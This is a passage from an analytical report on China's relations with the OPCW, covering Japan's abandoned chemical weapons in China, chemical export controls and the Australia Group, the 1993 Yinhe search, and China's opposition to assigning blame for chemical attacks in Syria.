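If the number returns to 241, China's share of all inspections will probably fall. The limit of 20 will still apply to its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, so any extra visits to China would have to be at Schedule 2 sites or the military laboratories. On 7 October 2026 the Council took a further decision on the draft budget for 2027, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of OPCW papers.

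## Why are Japan's abandoned chemical weapons still in China?

Japan's army left chemical weapons in China in the Second World War. Many are still there because Japan started destroying them only in 2010, three years after the treaty's deadline, and digging them up safely is slow. Japan accepts that it must destroy them and has destroyed about 150,000, but many more are still in the ground, most of them probably at one site in the north-east. China also says that Japan has not tried hard enough. It wants the OPCW to do more about these weapons, although it wants fewer visits to its own flame-retardant plants.

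### What the army left behind

In a position paper for the OPCW's 2023 review conference, China (2023) counted 1,241 documented uses of chemical weapons by Japanese forces, with more than 200,000 Chinese military and civilian casualties. The paper does not separate deaths from injuries or explain the count.

Shortly before Japan's defeat in 1945, its troops buried large quantities of chemical weapons in China or dumped them in rivers and lakes. By 2023 the weapons had turned up at more than 120 sites in 18 provinces and regions. The worst-affected area is around Qiqihar in Heilongjiang province, where the Japanese army's chemical warfare unit, Unit 516, had its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Japanese abandoned WWII chemical weapons continue to threaten public security in China* (2026). Many of the shells contain arsenic, which does not break down in soil or water.

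China says the weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war. It gave the same figure in 1992, so this is probably a rough minimum. Japan's reports to the OPCW in 2023 and 2024 contain no comparable casualty figures.

Accidents still happen during disposal work. On 26 May 2026, shells ruptured in Jilin province and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to Anadolu's *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China* (2026). The Japanese government said their injuries were not life-threatening.

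The largest burial site, Haerbaling in Jilin, dates from after the war. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2015), Chinese officials told visiting diplomats that China had tried to destroy the weapons itself but lacked the expertise and the money, so it moved them away from populated areas and buried them in two pits.

Some people in Japan have argued that the army handed its weapons over to the Chinese side rather than abandoning them. This matters legally because the treaty defines abandoned weapons as only those left without the other state's consent. The Japanese government has not relied on this argument. In a memorandum with China in July 1999, it acknowledged its responsibility and promised to destroy all the weapons, according to *OPCW’s visit to China offers an objective view*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

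### The duty and its deadlines

Under the treaty, Japan has to pay for destroying the weapons and supply the means, and China has to cooperate. China also agreed to let Japan destroy them on Chinese soil, which China describes as an enormous concession. The two governments signed a second memorandum in 2012, according to China Daily.

Japan's first deadline for destroying the weapons was in April 2007. The Executive Council then extended it to 29 April 2012, the latest date the treaty ordinarily allowed.

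However, the Verification Annex has a separate rule for abandoned weapons, which lets the Council change the time limit if the host state asks, alone or together with the state that abandoned them. Japan therefore needs China's agreement to get a later deadline. The Council adopted new plans in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the last two were joint Chinese and Japanese proposals.

China says Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the weapons, in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. China helped set the later deadlines that it now criticises Japan for missing, presumably because refusing would have left it with no timetable.

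### How teams find and destroy the weapons

Most finds are accidental. When someone reports a possible chemical shell, Chinese and Japanese experts investigate together and Japan organises the excavation. The sites include mountains, riverbeds and city districts. In Dunhua, a city in Jilin, the team built four-metre walls around a scrap dealer's yard to protect the neighbours. It dug up about 31,100 items, of which only 1,496 were abandoned chemical weapons. At Mudanjiang in Heilongjiang, 97% of the items were, according to Global Times' *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army*.

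The team next has to identify each item. Most are corroded or deformed after decades underground, and their markings and shape are often not enough to identify them, so the team uses X-rays to see what is inside. In April and May 2015, workers at Haerbaling X-rayed 1,050 stored items and confirmed that all but nine were abandoned chemical weapons. Workers keep the images in a database, seal each munition in an outer container and move it to a storehouse guarded by the Chinese military.

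The plant at Haerbaling destroys munitions in two ways:

- In a **controlled detonation chamber**, workers attach explosives to the munition and blow it up, which also destroys the poison. The method suits larger shells and those with a large bursting charge.
- In a **static detonation chamber**, heat of more than 550°C sets the munition off. An incinerator then burns what is left at 1,100°C. The method suits smaller shells and can take several at once.

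Japan also uses mobile plants, which it moves between storage sites to avoid transporting unstable shells over long distances. The first began work in Nanjing in 2010 and destroyed 35,681 items. Others followed in Shijiazhuang, Wuhan and Harbin.

Destruction at Haerbaling began slowly in December 2014. For one common type of 90 mm shell, the site's two chambers could together destroy 48 a day. They ran only on weekdays from April to November, because winter temperatures there fall to minus 30°C. At that rate, destroying 330,000 munitions would have taken about 40 years.

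### How the OPCW checks the work

Japan declares every confirmed weapon to the OPCW. The Verification Annex requires the Secretariat to inspect the weapons, compare its findings with the information from both governments and, if necessary, establish who abandoned them. Inspectors also visit the storehouses, as they did in Jiujiang and Wuhan in April 2023. They verify the destruction of the weapons too, and by May 2017 had confirmed that about 46,000 items were destroyed (OPCW, 2017).

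The three parties also meet regularly, and Japan reports to each regular session of the Executive Council. Council delegations have made seven visits since 2013, one of them online. In September 2024, Council members saw the excavation at Mudanjiang and the plant at Haerbaling (OPCW, 2024).

OPCW inspectors do not watch all of the destruction. Work resumed at Haerbaling in May 2021, but on-site inspections remained suspended until the end of 2022. For most of two working seasons, the OPCW had to rely on reports from the two governments and one online inspection. The lack of on-site inspections would be more worrying at an ordinary weapons plant, where one government controls the site and the records. At Haerbaling in 2015, about 190 Chinese staff supported the Japanese teams, so China would probably have noticed if Japan had counted shells as destroyed when they were not.

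### How many are left?

The table shows running totals for all of China. The early totals come from documents published by the OPCW, including a Japanese statement to the 2021 conference. The March 2023 totals come from a paper by Japan (2023), and the August 2024 totals come from Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024). The 2025 totals come from statements Japan made in the middle of the year and in November (Japan 2025). The latest come from Japan's ambassador, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MICHII Rokuichiro* (Michii 2026).

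| Date | Recovered and declared | Destroyed | Declared but not yet destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 52,573 | 37,956 | 14,617 |
| Mid-2017 | About 56,000 | About 46,000 | About 10,000 |
| Late 2021 | About 90,000 | About 60,000 | About 30,000 |
| March 2023 | 98,293 | 65,894 | 32,399 |
| August 2024 | 127,425 | 105,405 | 22,020 |
| May 2025 | About 153,700 | About 127,000 | About 26,700 |
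| October 2025 | About 170,000 | Almost 140,000 | About 30,000 |
| February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

Japan destroyed more of the abandoned chemical weapons in the three years to February 2026 than in all the years before. But excavation sped up as much as destruction did, so the number of weapons waiting in storage has hardly changed since March 2023.

Nobody knows how many of the weapons are still buried. An early Japanese estimate put about 670,000 at Haerbaling alone. By 2015 China was using a figure of about 330,000 and Japan a range of 300,000 to 400,000. The estimates most likely fell because surveys improved. A Chinese official told the Council's delegation that joint investigations at the site since 1995 had affected the accuracy of the estimate. Japan had destroyed only 249 items there by the end of May 2015 and had about 7,000 more in storage, too few to explain the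 drop.

The lower figure is still uncertain. By March 2023 the teams had recovered 38,268 items at Haerbaling, or about 12% of 330,000. In July 2026 the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *‘주머니 손’ 중국 외교부 국장, 일본에 전쟁 중 중국에 묻은 화학무기* that more than 100,000 were still buried across China, with the largest number at Haerbaling.

### Who is responsible for the delay?

China's main complaint is that Japan has invested too little. Japan replies that it had spent about €3.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2021, when it had destroyed some 60,000 items, or roughly €50,000 per item, including the cost of building the plants. Japan budgeted a record €488 million for fiscal year 2022.

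The results at Haerbaling support China's complaint. In October 2022 Japan began using new chambers there with 12 times the capacity of the earlier model. The plant destroyed 23,800 items from 2014 to March 2023 and another 32,680 in the next 17 months. The pandemic and a long test period held down the earlier number, but Japan could probably have gone faster by buying the larger chambers sooner.

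Spending has since fallen. Japan reported a 6.8% drop in 2025, according to the Gansu provincial government's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*. According to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), the Chinese delegation said Japan had cut the budget by another 22% in 2026. The decline is hard to reconcile with a 2027 deadline, although some decline might be normal once the expensive equipment is in place.

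The second complaint is that Japan has not given full and accurate information about burial sites, so people find the weapons by chance and sometimes get hurt. A Japanese official told the 2015 delegation that almost all the documents had been lost. Japan says it has given China everything it has:

- material on weapons production and troop deployments, in 1993
- the locations of arsenals and depots, with statements by former soldiers, in 2005
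- six interviews with former military personnel, in 2006 and 2007

China suspects that more records exist. A Chinese researcher quoted by Global Times said that many of the documents on Japan's chemical warfare had been destroyed or concealed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Japan is withholding any. Missing records cannot explain the delay at Haerbaling, because China buried the weapons there itself, but they matter much more at the scattered sites.

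China also wants Japan to deal with contaminated soil and water. Its legal case for this is weaker, because the treaty requires Japan to provide resources "for the purpose of destroying abandoned chemical weapons", wording that does not mention cleaning the ground around them. Japan has built facilities at Haerbaling to treat the hazardous waste from its own operations. China asked the 2023 review conference to have the OPCW's scientific advisers study the wider contamination, which suggests it knew the question was open.

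Japan says it cannot set the pace alone. It depends on China to help choose and build the sites, transport the weapons, obtain explosives, guard the storehouses and handle permits. Chinese environmental rules also apply, including 78 standards written for Haerbaling. In November 2014 the mobile plant at Shijiazhuang stopped after China reported possible emissions of dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning. In 2015 Haerbaling did not have enough electricity to excavate and destroy weapons at the same time.

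These obstacles are real, but most of them come from the precautions needed to handle old chemical weapons safely near Chinese towns, and it is reasonable for China to insist on those. Japan has a better argument about the sites at Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun. The two governments were supposed to agree on an excavation plan for these sites by the end of 2023 but had not done so by August 2024. Japan called it "unacceptable" to hold one side responsible for failing to reach a mutual agreement.

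### Will Japan meet the 2027 dates?

The OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022) sets the current timetable. Its 2027 deadline covers only some of the weapons, though people often speak of it as the deadline for all of them.

| Weapons | Target in the 2022 plan | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| In storehouses elsewhere in China and declared by the end of 2022 | Destroy by the end of 2027, with Wuhan finished in 2024 and Xinzhou in 2025 | Work at Wuhan began in May 2024; Xinzhou was waiting for the same mobile plant in August 2024 |
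| Buried or stored at and around Haerbaling | Destroy by the end of 2027 | 56,480 destroyed by August 2024 |
| Liaoyuan | Choose a method by the end of 2024 and start in early 2026; no end date | Tests in April 2024 |
| Mudanjiang, Yichun and Dunhua | Use best efforts to finish excavation by the end of 2025 | Mudanjiang unfinished in September 2026 |
| Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun | Agree on a plan by the end of 2023; no end date | No agreement by August 2024 |

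Liaoyuan, in Jilin, is a separate technical problem. It holds a mixture of other substances and "yellow" agents, the Japanese army's name for blistering poisons such as mustard gas. In March 2024 the teams moved some of the mixture to Haerbaling to test whether the chambers there could destroy it. In March 2026 neither Michii nor his Chinese counterpart told the Council whether work at Liaoyuan had started.

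Japan planned to finish destroying the weapons by the end of November 2027, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, but it is very unlikely to do so. From March 2023 to February 2026 it destroyed about 28,000 items per working season. At that pace it would destroy another 56,000 in 2026 and 2027. It already had almost 34,000 in storage, so it could destroy only about 22,000 newly excavated ones. If more than 100,000 are still buried, Japan would have to more than double its pace to destroy them all in time. The 2027 dates cover the weapons at Haerbaling, but not some of those elsewhere.

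If the estimate of 330,000 weapons at Haerbaling is right, the delay will be much longer. Even if every weapon that Japan destroyed between August 2024 and February 2026 came from there, about 230,000 would remain, and destroying them would take eight more seasons at the recent pace.

The 2022 plan lets the two governments propose new dates to the Council if they destroy newly declared weapons before older ones, or if the delay has causes that "cannot be attributed to either side". This gives both governments a reason to argue now about who caused the delay. Japan can point to the tens of thousands of weapons it has declared since 2022, while China blames the delay on Japan's lack of effort.

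Japan and China argued about the abandoned weapons at the OPCW's annual conference in The Hague in November 2025. Japan presented its progress and said it had consistently devoted substantial resources to the work. China's representative, Wang Daxue, replied that Japan's report avoided "the fundamental problems". More than a dozen states, including Russia, South Africa and Tunisia, supported China, according to El Balad's *بكين تحث طوكيو على الإسراع في التخلص من الأسلحة الكيميائية المهجورة*, an Egyptian news report based on Xinhua's.

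In March 2026 Shen told the Council that the risk of a fifth extension was rising. In June an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *两名日方人员处理日遗化武时不慎染毒 新销毁计划即将到期* (2026), also questioned whether Japan could finish on time.

China repeated the warning at the next annual conference, in November 2026. On 25 November it hosted an event on the subject, and more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, called the destruction "a difficult task, but one that must be accomplished". On 26 November Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun blamed the slow progress on Japan's "distorted view of history" and its spending, according to Sputnik's *China Urges Japan to Speed Up Removal of WWII-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

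### China as the injured party

China is the country under inspection in most of its dealings with the OPCW, but over the abandoned weapons it is the injured party, with a legal claim against Japan. Japan has to report to the Council on its progress in destroying them, and China can respond in front of governments that might otherwise be asking about Chinese laboratories. Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, China can call the abandoned weapons the biggest real obstacle to a world free of chemical weapons.

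This gives China a practical reason to want strong verification. In a 2023 paper, China asked the OPCW to keep providing resources for verifying the destruction and to continue its visits and inspections. Shen went further in 2026 and called for "strengthened actions in monitoring and verification" to make sure Japan destroys everything. Inspections give China independent evidence of what Japan has destroyed, and they let other governments confirm that the danger exists without relying on China's account.

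These inspections are also politically easier for China to accept than inspections of its factories. Inspectors enter storehouses under Chinese military guard, but they are checking whether Japan is meeting its obligations, and they do not need to examine a Chinese company's process or customer list.

China has had less success in getting the OPCW to blame Japan. The Council's 2015 delegation praised both governments for their commitment, and OPCW officials have since stressed the importance of the work without saying who is at fault. The Council can press Japan and approve new deadlines, but it has not punished Japan for missing earlier ones.

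The dispute has also become part of a wider quarrel between China and Japan. In the same March 2026 speech, Shen linked the slow destruction of the weapons to the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan and to what he called Japan's remilitarisation. In July, while Chinese officials were refusing other contacts with Japan, a senior Chinese diplomat, Liu Jinsong, inspected Haerbaling and pressed the Japanese managers to hurry. The two governments will still have to agree on a new timetable if Japan misses the 2027 dates.

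## How does the treaty tie chemical trade to inspection, and why does China oppose the Australia Group?

Joining the treaty gave China a legal claim on Japan and also the right to trade in chemicals that members may not sell to outsiders. A country that stays out to avoid inspection loses that trade. China objects that it accepted inspection and still faces export controls coordinated by the Australia Group. China has no say in this informal group of 42 states and the European Union.

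### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty text published by the OPCW sets out the trade rules in Parts VI to VIII of the Verification Annex. The rules are strictest for the chemicals most useful for weapons.

| Chemicals | Sale to another member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection, with 30 days' notice to the Secretariat | Forbidden |
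| Schedule 2 | Allowed | Forbidden since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Allowed | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members covers both purchases and sales. It began in April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Until then, members could still sell these chemicals to non-members with an end-use certificate, so governments that had not joined had three years before they lost their suppliers and customers.

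The buyer's government issues the end-use certificate, not the company. The government must promise that the chemicals will serve only permitted purposes and that nobody will re-export them. It must also state their types, quantities and end uses, and the name and address of each end user. But OPCW inspectors cannot visit a factory in a non-member state to check any of this.

These rules cover only scheduled chemicals, according to a World Trade Organization guide to export regulations. Most of what the chemical industry sells is not on any schedule. The ban also affects few countries today, since only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

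### What staying outside would have cost China

There appears to be no published estimate of what China would have lost by staying out of the treaty. Under the treaty's trade rules, it would have lost almost nothing in the 1990s, because the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members had not begun and they needed only certificates. The main losses would have started in 2000, but China could foresee them when it ratified.

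The number of Schedule 2 plants gives a rough idea of how much China exported in Schedule 2 chemicals. In 2015, 38 of China's 1,425 declared facilities, or 2.7%, were Schedule 2 plants. China exported roughly $10 billion of chemicals a year in the late 1990s. If Schedule 2 chemicals had made up 2.7% of those exports, the ban would have cost about $270 million a year. The true figure was probably lower, because the 1,425 facilities leave out chemical plants that China does not have to declare, and because demand for Schedule 2 flame retardants has grown since the 1990s.

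Chinese factories would also have lost foreign supplies of these chemicals, although China's large chemical industry could have made many of them itself. A larger risk was that members might extend the ban to Schedule 3 chemicals, since China had more than four times as many Schedule 3 facilities as Schedule 2 ones. The treaty required members to consider, after five years, whether Schedule 3 trade with non-members needed further measures. Members have never agreed to ban this trade, but China could not have known that in 1997. Trade was thus a real but modest reason to join.

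### What Article XI has delivered

Article XI promises freer chemical trade among members. When governments carry out the treaty, they must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of other members. They must also review their own rules on chemical trade to make them consistent with the treaty.

In practice, Article XI has mostly produced training. The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) reports that in the year to August 2025, the Secretariat ran 35 courses, seminars and workshops for 882 people from 122 member states. The Secretariat also supported 23 research projects and 10 fellowships. The report's chapter on the exchange of chemicals and equipment has only two short paragraphs, about consultations and sharing information. A separate programme transfers used laboratory equipment between countries, but it depends on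 donations.

This training is useful, and Chinese companies have hosted some of the trainees, but it does not help a factory that cannot get an export licence for a reactor it wants to buy abroad.

### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group began in 1985, 12 years before the treaty entered into force, after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. Brockmann (2025) recounts this history in *The Australia Group at 40*, a paper for a European network of think tanks. The Group had 15 founding members, and Australia has always chaired it.

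Members agree on five lists: chemical ingredients, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal diseases and toxins, and plant diseases. The chemical lists go further than the treaty in two ways:

- They include **chemicals on none of the treaty's schedules**. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) shows the treaty schedule for each ingredient, and marks some, such as potassium fluoride, as "Not Listed".
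- They include **equipment**, on which the treaty places no trade controls. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) even tells governments to watch for goods that contain a listed component someone could remove.

A German company that wants to sell potassium fluoride to a factory in China needs a licence from the German government. Officials use the Group's guidelines to assess the buyer and the risk of diversion. If they refuse the licence, they tell the other members in confidence. Under the "no undercut" policy, another member that receives an application for much the same sale must consult Germany before approving it. Members also have "catch-all" controls, which let them block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for weapons.

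The Group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and a licence requirement is not a ban. The Group has influence because many large chemical exporters apply the same lists, and many other countries have copied those lists.

China has neither joined the Australia Group nor declared that it follows the group's guidelines. To join, a country must make, export or tranship listed goods, enforce controls on all of them, and be a member "in good standing" of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Every existing member must also agree. A country can instead declare on its own that it follows the guidelines, which needs nobody's approval. The Australia Group (2026) reported that Albania and Montenegro did this in 2025, the first countries since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

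### Two readings of the same treaty

China accepted inspections as the treaty's way of finding out whether a member misuses chemicals. It thought the bargain was that if inspectors found nothing wrong, other members should have no reason to treat Chinese buyers as suspects. It objects that the Australia Group, which it did not choose and cannot easily join, writes a second set of rules, discusses buyers in secret and gives them no way to appeal.

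Many developing countries agreed from the start. Brockmann records that non-aligned states expected Article XI to rule out barriers to chemical trade. The treaty's chief negotiator reasoned similarly in 1992.

The Group replies by citing Article I, which forbids the Convention's members to assist anyone "in any way" with chemical weapons. A government that lets a company sell ingredients to a weapons programme could break this rule even if the buyer's country is also a member. Governments use export licences to avoid this. The Group says its guidelines are consistent with Article I, and they commit its own members not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. In June 2026 the Group added that controls make sensitive trade possible by creating confidence.

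The Group has the stronger argument on the substance. Treaty membership does not show that a buyer is honest, as Syria proved, and routine inspections cover only declared sites. For example, the treaty lets members sell each other chloropicrin, a choking agent, without an end-use certificate because it is on Schedule 3. In 2026 the Group called for strict export controls on it because of its alleged use against Ukraine. The United States accuses Russia, a treaty member, of using it.

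China's argument is stronger on procedure. A refused buyer may never learn what it was suspected of, and nobody outside the Group can check whether members refuse licences for security reasons or to protect their own industries. But China has published little evidence that the Group's controls stop much innocent trade.

The two sides are also closer on export controls in general than their statements suggest. In 2004 China did not veto UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. The remaining dispute is mostly over who writes the control lists and who can question a refusal to export.

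### The search of the *Yinhe*

China's distrust of American accusations about its chemical exports goes back to the *Yinhe*, a cargo ship that the United States stopped from entering the Persian Gulf in 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it was taking two chemicals from Dalian, in north-east China, to Iran: thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make nerve agents.

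The first American approach was cautious. In ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018), a US diplomat recalls that American officials assumed Beijing did not know what its companies were shipping. They asked the Foreign Ministry whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad. The ministry replied the next day that selling it to Iran would be illegal. The American ambassador, Stapleton Roy, then brought up the ship itself.

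According to The Independent, President Jiang Zemin told visiting members of the US Congress that the ship carried no banned ingredients, and China offered to let the cargo be checked in Dubai. The governments settled on the Saudi port of Dammam, with Saudi officials directing the search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), published during the talks.

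After the search turned up neither chemical, the State Department called the affair "unfortunate" but did not apologise. China demanded an apology and compensation, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a front-page editorial on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Some American officials suggested that the crew had unloaded the chemicals or thrown them overboard. The shipping company called this "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*.

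Another explanation came from Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to the United States. He told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals had been on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs had forbidden their export. He said Beijing learned of the planned shipment only by intercepting an American agent's report. If he was right, American intelligence had learned of a real plan but did not know that the chemicals were never loaded. His account is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources in China and remains unproven.

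Chinese officials said publicly that the United States had acted on false intelligence and should pay for the damage. The case also gave China a concrete example for its later warnings about abuse of inspections. Only a search could have cleared the ship, which is an argument for inspections, but it is unclear whether anyone in Beijing saw it that way.

Today's treaty rules would not forbid the alleged sale in itself. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 and thionyl chloride is on Schedule 3. China and Iran both joined the treaty in 1997, so their companies may trade in either chemical for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group also lists both chemicals, so a company in one of its member countries would need a licence to sell them to Iran.

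### Sanctions and China's own controls

After the *Yinhe*, the United States kept accusing Chinese companies of supplying Iran, but it now punished them. According to NTI, it sanctioned Chinese firms or individuals in 1997, 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2005 over ingredients for chemical weapons and equipment to make them. The 1997 sanctions came in May, less than a month after the treaty took effect, so from Beijing's point of view, joining had not earned China much trust.

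These were American decisions, not the Group's. China's complaints often combine the two, which makes them harder to assess. A company under US sanctions has lost business because one government accused it of a specific sale, while one that needs a licence under the Group's lists may only have to wait for approval.

China tightened its own rules during the same period. In October 2002 it issued export rules and a control list for chemicals outside the treaty's schedules and for related equipment and technology, the two areas in which the Group goes beyond the treaty. China has held regular consultations with the Group since 2006, and NTI describes its chemical controls as "in line with" the Group's lists.

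In cases that China's Ministry of Commerce has made public, officials stopped private companies from sending sodium cyanide, potassium bifluoride and glass-lined equipment to Iran and North Korea. None of these goods is on the treaty's schedules, but all are of kinds the Australia Group controls. So China was restricting trade with Iran, another treaty member, in much the way it objects to when others do it. It could reply that these are its own rules, not those of a closed group.

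It is less certain how closely the lists match today, because NTI's assessment dates from about 2015 and the Group has updated its lists several times since, most recently in 2026. China merged its various lists into a single list of dual-use goods in December 2024. Only an item-by-item comparison would show whether China has adopted all of the Group's additions.

Enforcement probably differs more than the lists do. NTI found that small and medium-sized exporters were a particular problem, and that local officials might be unwilling to act against powerful state-owned companies. China also published few cases, so outsiders could not tell how often it caught violators.

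Because China is outside the Group, it also does not receive members' confidential notices of refused sales and has not promised to respect them. If Germany refuses a suspicious buyer, that buyer can try a Chinese supplier, and Chinese officials may not know about the refusal. Both sides would gain if China received and respected these notices, but contact between them seems to have become less frequent. Brockmann's selection of the Group's outreach meetings includes China only for 2012–13.

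China could formally adopt the guidelines without anyone's permission. It has probably held back because adopting them would endorse rules it had no part in writing and weaken its position as a spokesman for developing countries.

### The campaign for "peaceful uses"

China has also taken its complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The resolutions cover technology in general, so they also support China's objections to controls on computer chips. All 42 states in the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan follows the Group's guidelines but voted for all three, so a government can find the lists useful and still share China's complaint.

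At the OPCW, China submitted its own paper on the subject in March 2023. By May it had 14 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Cuba and Syria. Their joint version, *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2023), does not name the Australia Group, but it accuses "certain countries" of having "abused non-proliferation export control". It calls the peaceful use of science a basic human right and asks members to:

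- remove all trade restrictions that are incompatible with the treaty, including unilateral sanctions
- set up a working group to identify "undue restrictions", with a report from the Secretariat
- create a mechanism to review refusals to sell chemicals, equipment or technology to other members
- report regularly on their own refusals, with developed countries going first

The review of refusals is the most important proposal, because it would open the Group's confidential decisions to every treaty member. A government would have to explain why it distrusted a buyer, and the buyer could show that the suspicion was wrong. But the explanation might reveal an intelligence source, and a state with a secret weapons programme could learn which of its front companies had been discovered. A small panel sworn to secrecy could reduce these risks, though the paper does not propose one.

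The paper cites no specific refusal and gives no figures for lost trade, which weakens its case. Its sponsors also weaken the case, because they include Russia and Syria, which the United States has found in breach of the treaty. The 2023 review conference ended without an agreed final document. The members' last major decision on Article XI, made in 2011, is still the framework for the Secretariat's work.

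China has kept up the argument in milder language. In October 2025, Shen Jian asked a UN committee to advance non-proliferation and peaceful uses "in a balanced way" (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). He urged countries to carry out Article XI and Resolution 1540 together, and so accepted that export controls have a place. A month later, the Chinese delegation to the OPCW called the peaceful use of chemistry a right that the treaty grants its members.

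China's *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) was sharper, saying that nobody should set the treaty aside to create "a completely separate system". This would fit the Australia Group, but China probably also had investigations in mind. A white paper that China's State Council Information Office published the same month used similar words against attempts to bypass the treaty's procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks.

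## Why does China accept inspectors but oppose findings of blame for Syria?

China's warning against a "completely separate system" is also consistent with its position in its longest dispute within the OPCW. In June 2018 the members told the Secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China voted against the decision and still says the Convention gives the OPCW no power to do this. But China backed Syria's disarmament in 2013, and it lets OPCW inspectors into its own factories more than 30 times a year.

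### Declarations, attacks and perpetrators

The Secretariat has three tasks in Syria, and until 2025 it had a separate team for each. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), one of its monthly reports, describes the teams' work. The right-hand column summarises China's statements in 2025 and 2026.

| Question | Team until 2025 | China's position |
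|---|---|---|
| Is Syria's declaration complete? | Declaration Assessment Team | The Secretariat and Syria should settle this through dialogue |
| Did anyone use a chemical weapon? | Fact-Finding Mission | Investigators may look into it if they keep strictly to the Convention |
| Who used it? | Investigation and Identification Team | The OPCW has no mandate to answer this |

On 1 June 2025 a new Office of Special Missions took over all three tasks.

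Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A government can hide a stockpile and still be innocent of a particular attack. Samples can show that a cylinder released chlorine without showing who dropped it.

Inspections of Chinese factories are closest to checking declarations, and their results stay confidential. A finding of blame for an attack is far more damaging, because the Secretariat says publicly that a particular government did what the treaty forbids.

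### From disarmament to suspension

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013. On 27 September, the Executive Council and the UN Security Council adopted decisions on eliminating its chemical weapons. China supported the plan, although it could have vetoed the UN resolution as a permanent member of the Security Council. China also helped escort the shipments of Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in 2014. Other members have since destroyed all of those chemicals, and the Secretariat has verified the destruction of the 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

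This plan was easy for China to support because Syria had joined the treaty, its chemical weapons were leaving the country, and nobody had to rule on who had carried out earlier attacks.

The Secretariat has raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014. By February 2026, it had resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, or that inspectors could not verify.

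Chemical attacks also continued. The Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the United Nations investigated some of them, and the Executive Council adopted a decision on its reports in November 2016. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the Conference of the States Parties gave the job of identifying perpetrators to the OPCW's own Secretariat. China voted against this decision, which led to the Investigation and Identification Team ("the Team").

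The change probably mattered to China practically as well as legally. China has a veto in the Security Council, but only one of 193 votes in the Conference.

The next step was a penalty. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do the following:

- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in attacks on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and the facilities connected with them
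- resolve every outstanding issue about its original declaration

Syria did none of this in time. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, by 87 votes to 15. The 87 states in favour were 85% of those voting for or against, but fewer than half of the OPCW's members.

China opposed the suspension and has treated such votes as a sign that the organisation is breaking apart. It had been calling for agreement since at least July 2019, when Xu (2019), in *Statement by Ambassador Xu Hong, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, hoped the Council's new chairman would reinforce "unity and consensus". Tan (2021), in *Statement By Ambassador Tan Jian, the Chinese Permanent Representative to the OPCW*, used almost the same words to the next chairman two years later, less than three months after the suspension.

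### The Team's finding on Kafr Zeita

The Team investigates an incident only after the Secretariat has concluded that someone used, or probably used, chemical weapons. It does not investigate cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported. Its mandate is to identify the perpetrators by reporting all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

The Team's fifth report, issued on 21 January 2026, is about an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, when government forces were trying to stop the opposition from advancing on the city of Hama. According to the OPCW, the Team concluded that a Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40. The helicopter had come from Hama airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, a pro-government unit.

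The cylinder ruptured when it hit a cave system in a valley, near two ventilation openings and about 300 metres from a hospital. It tumbled to rest near the entrance to the caves, and the chlorine spread through the valley. The Team listed 35 injured people by name and found that the gas had affected dozens more.

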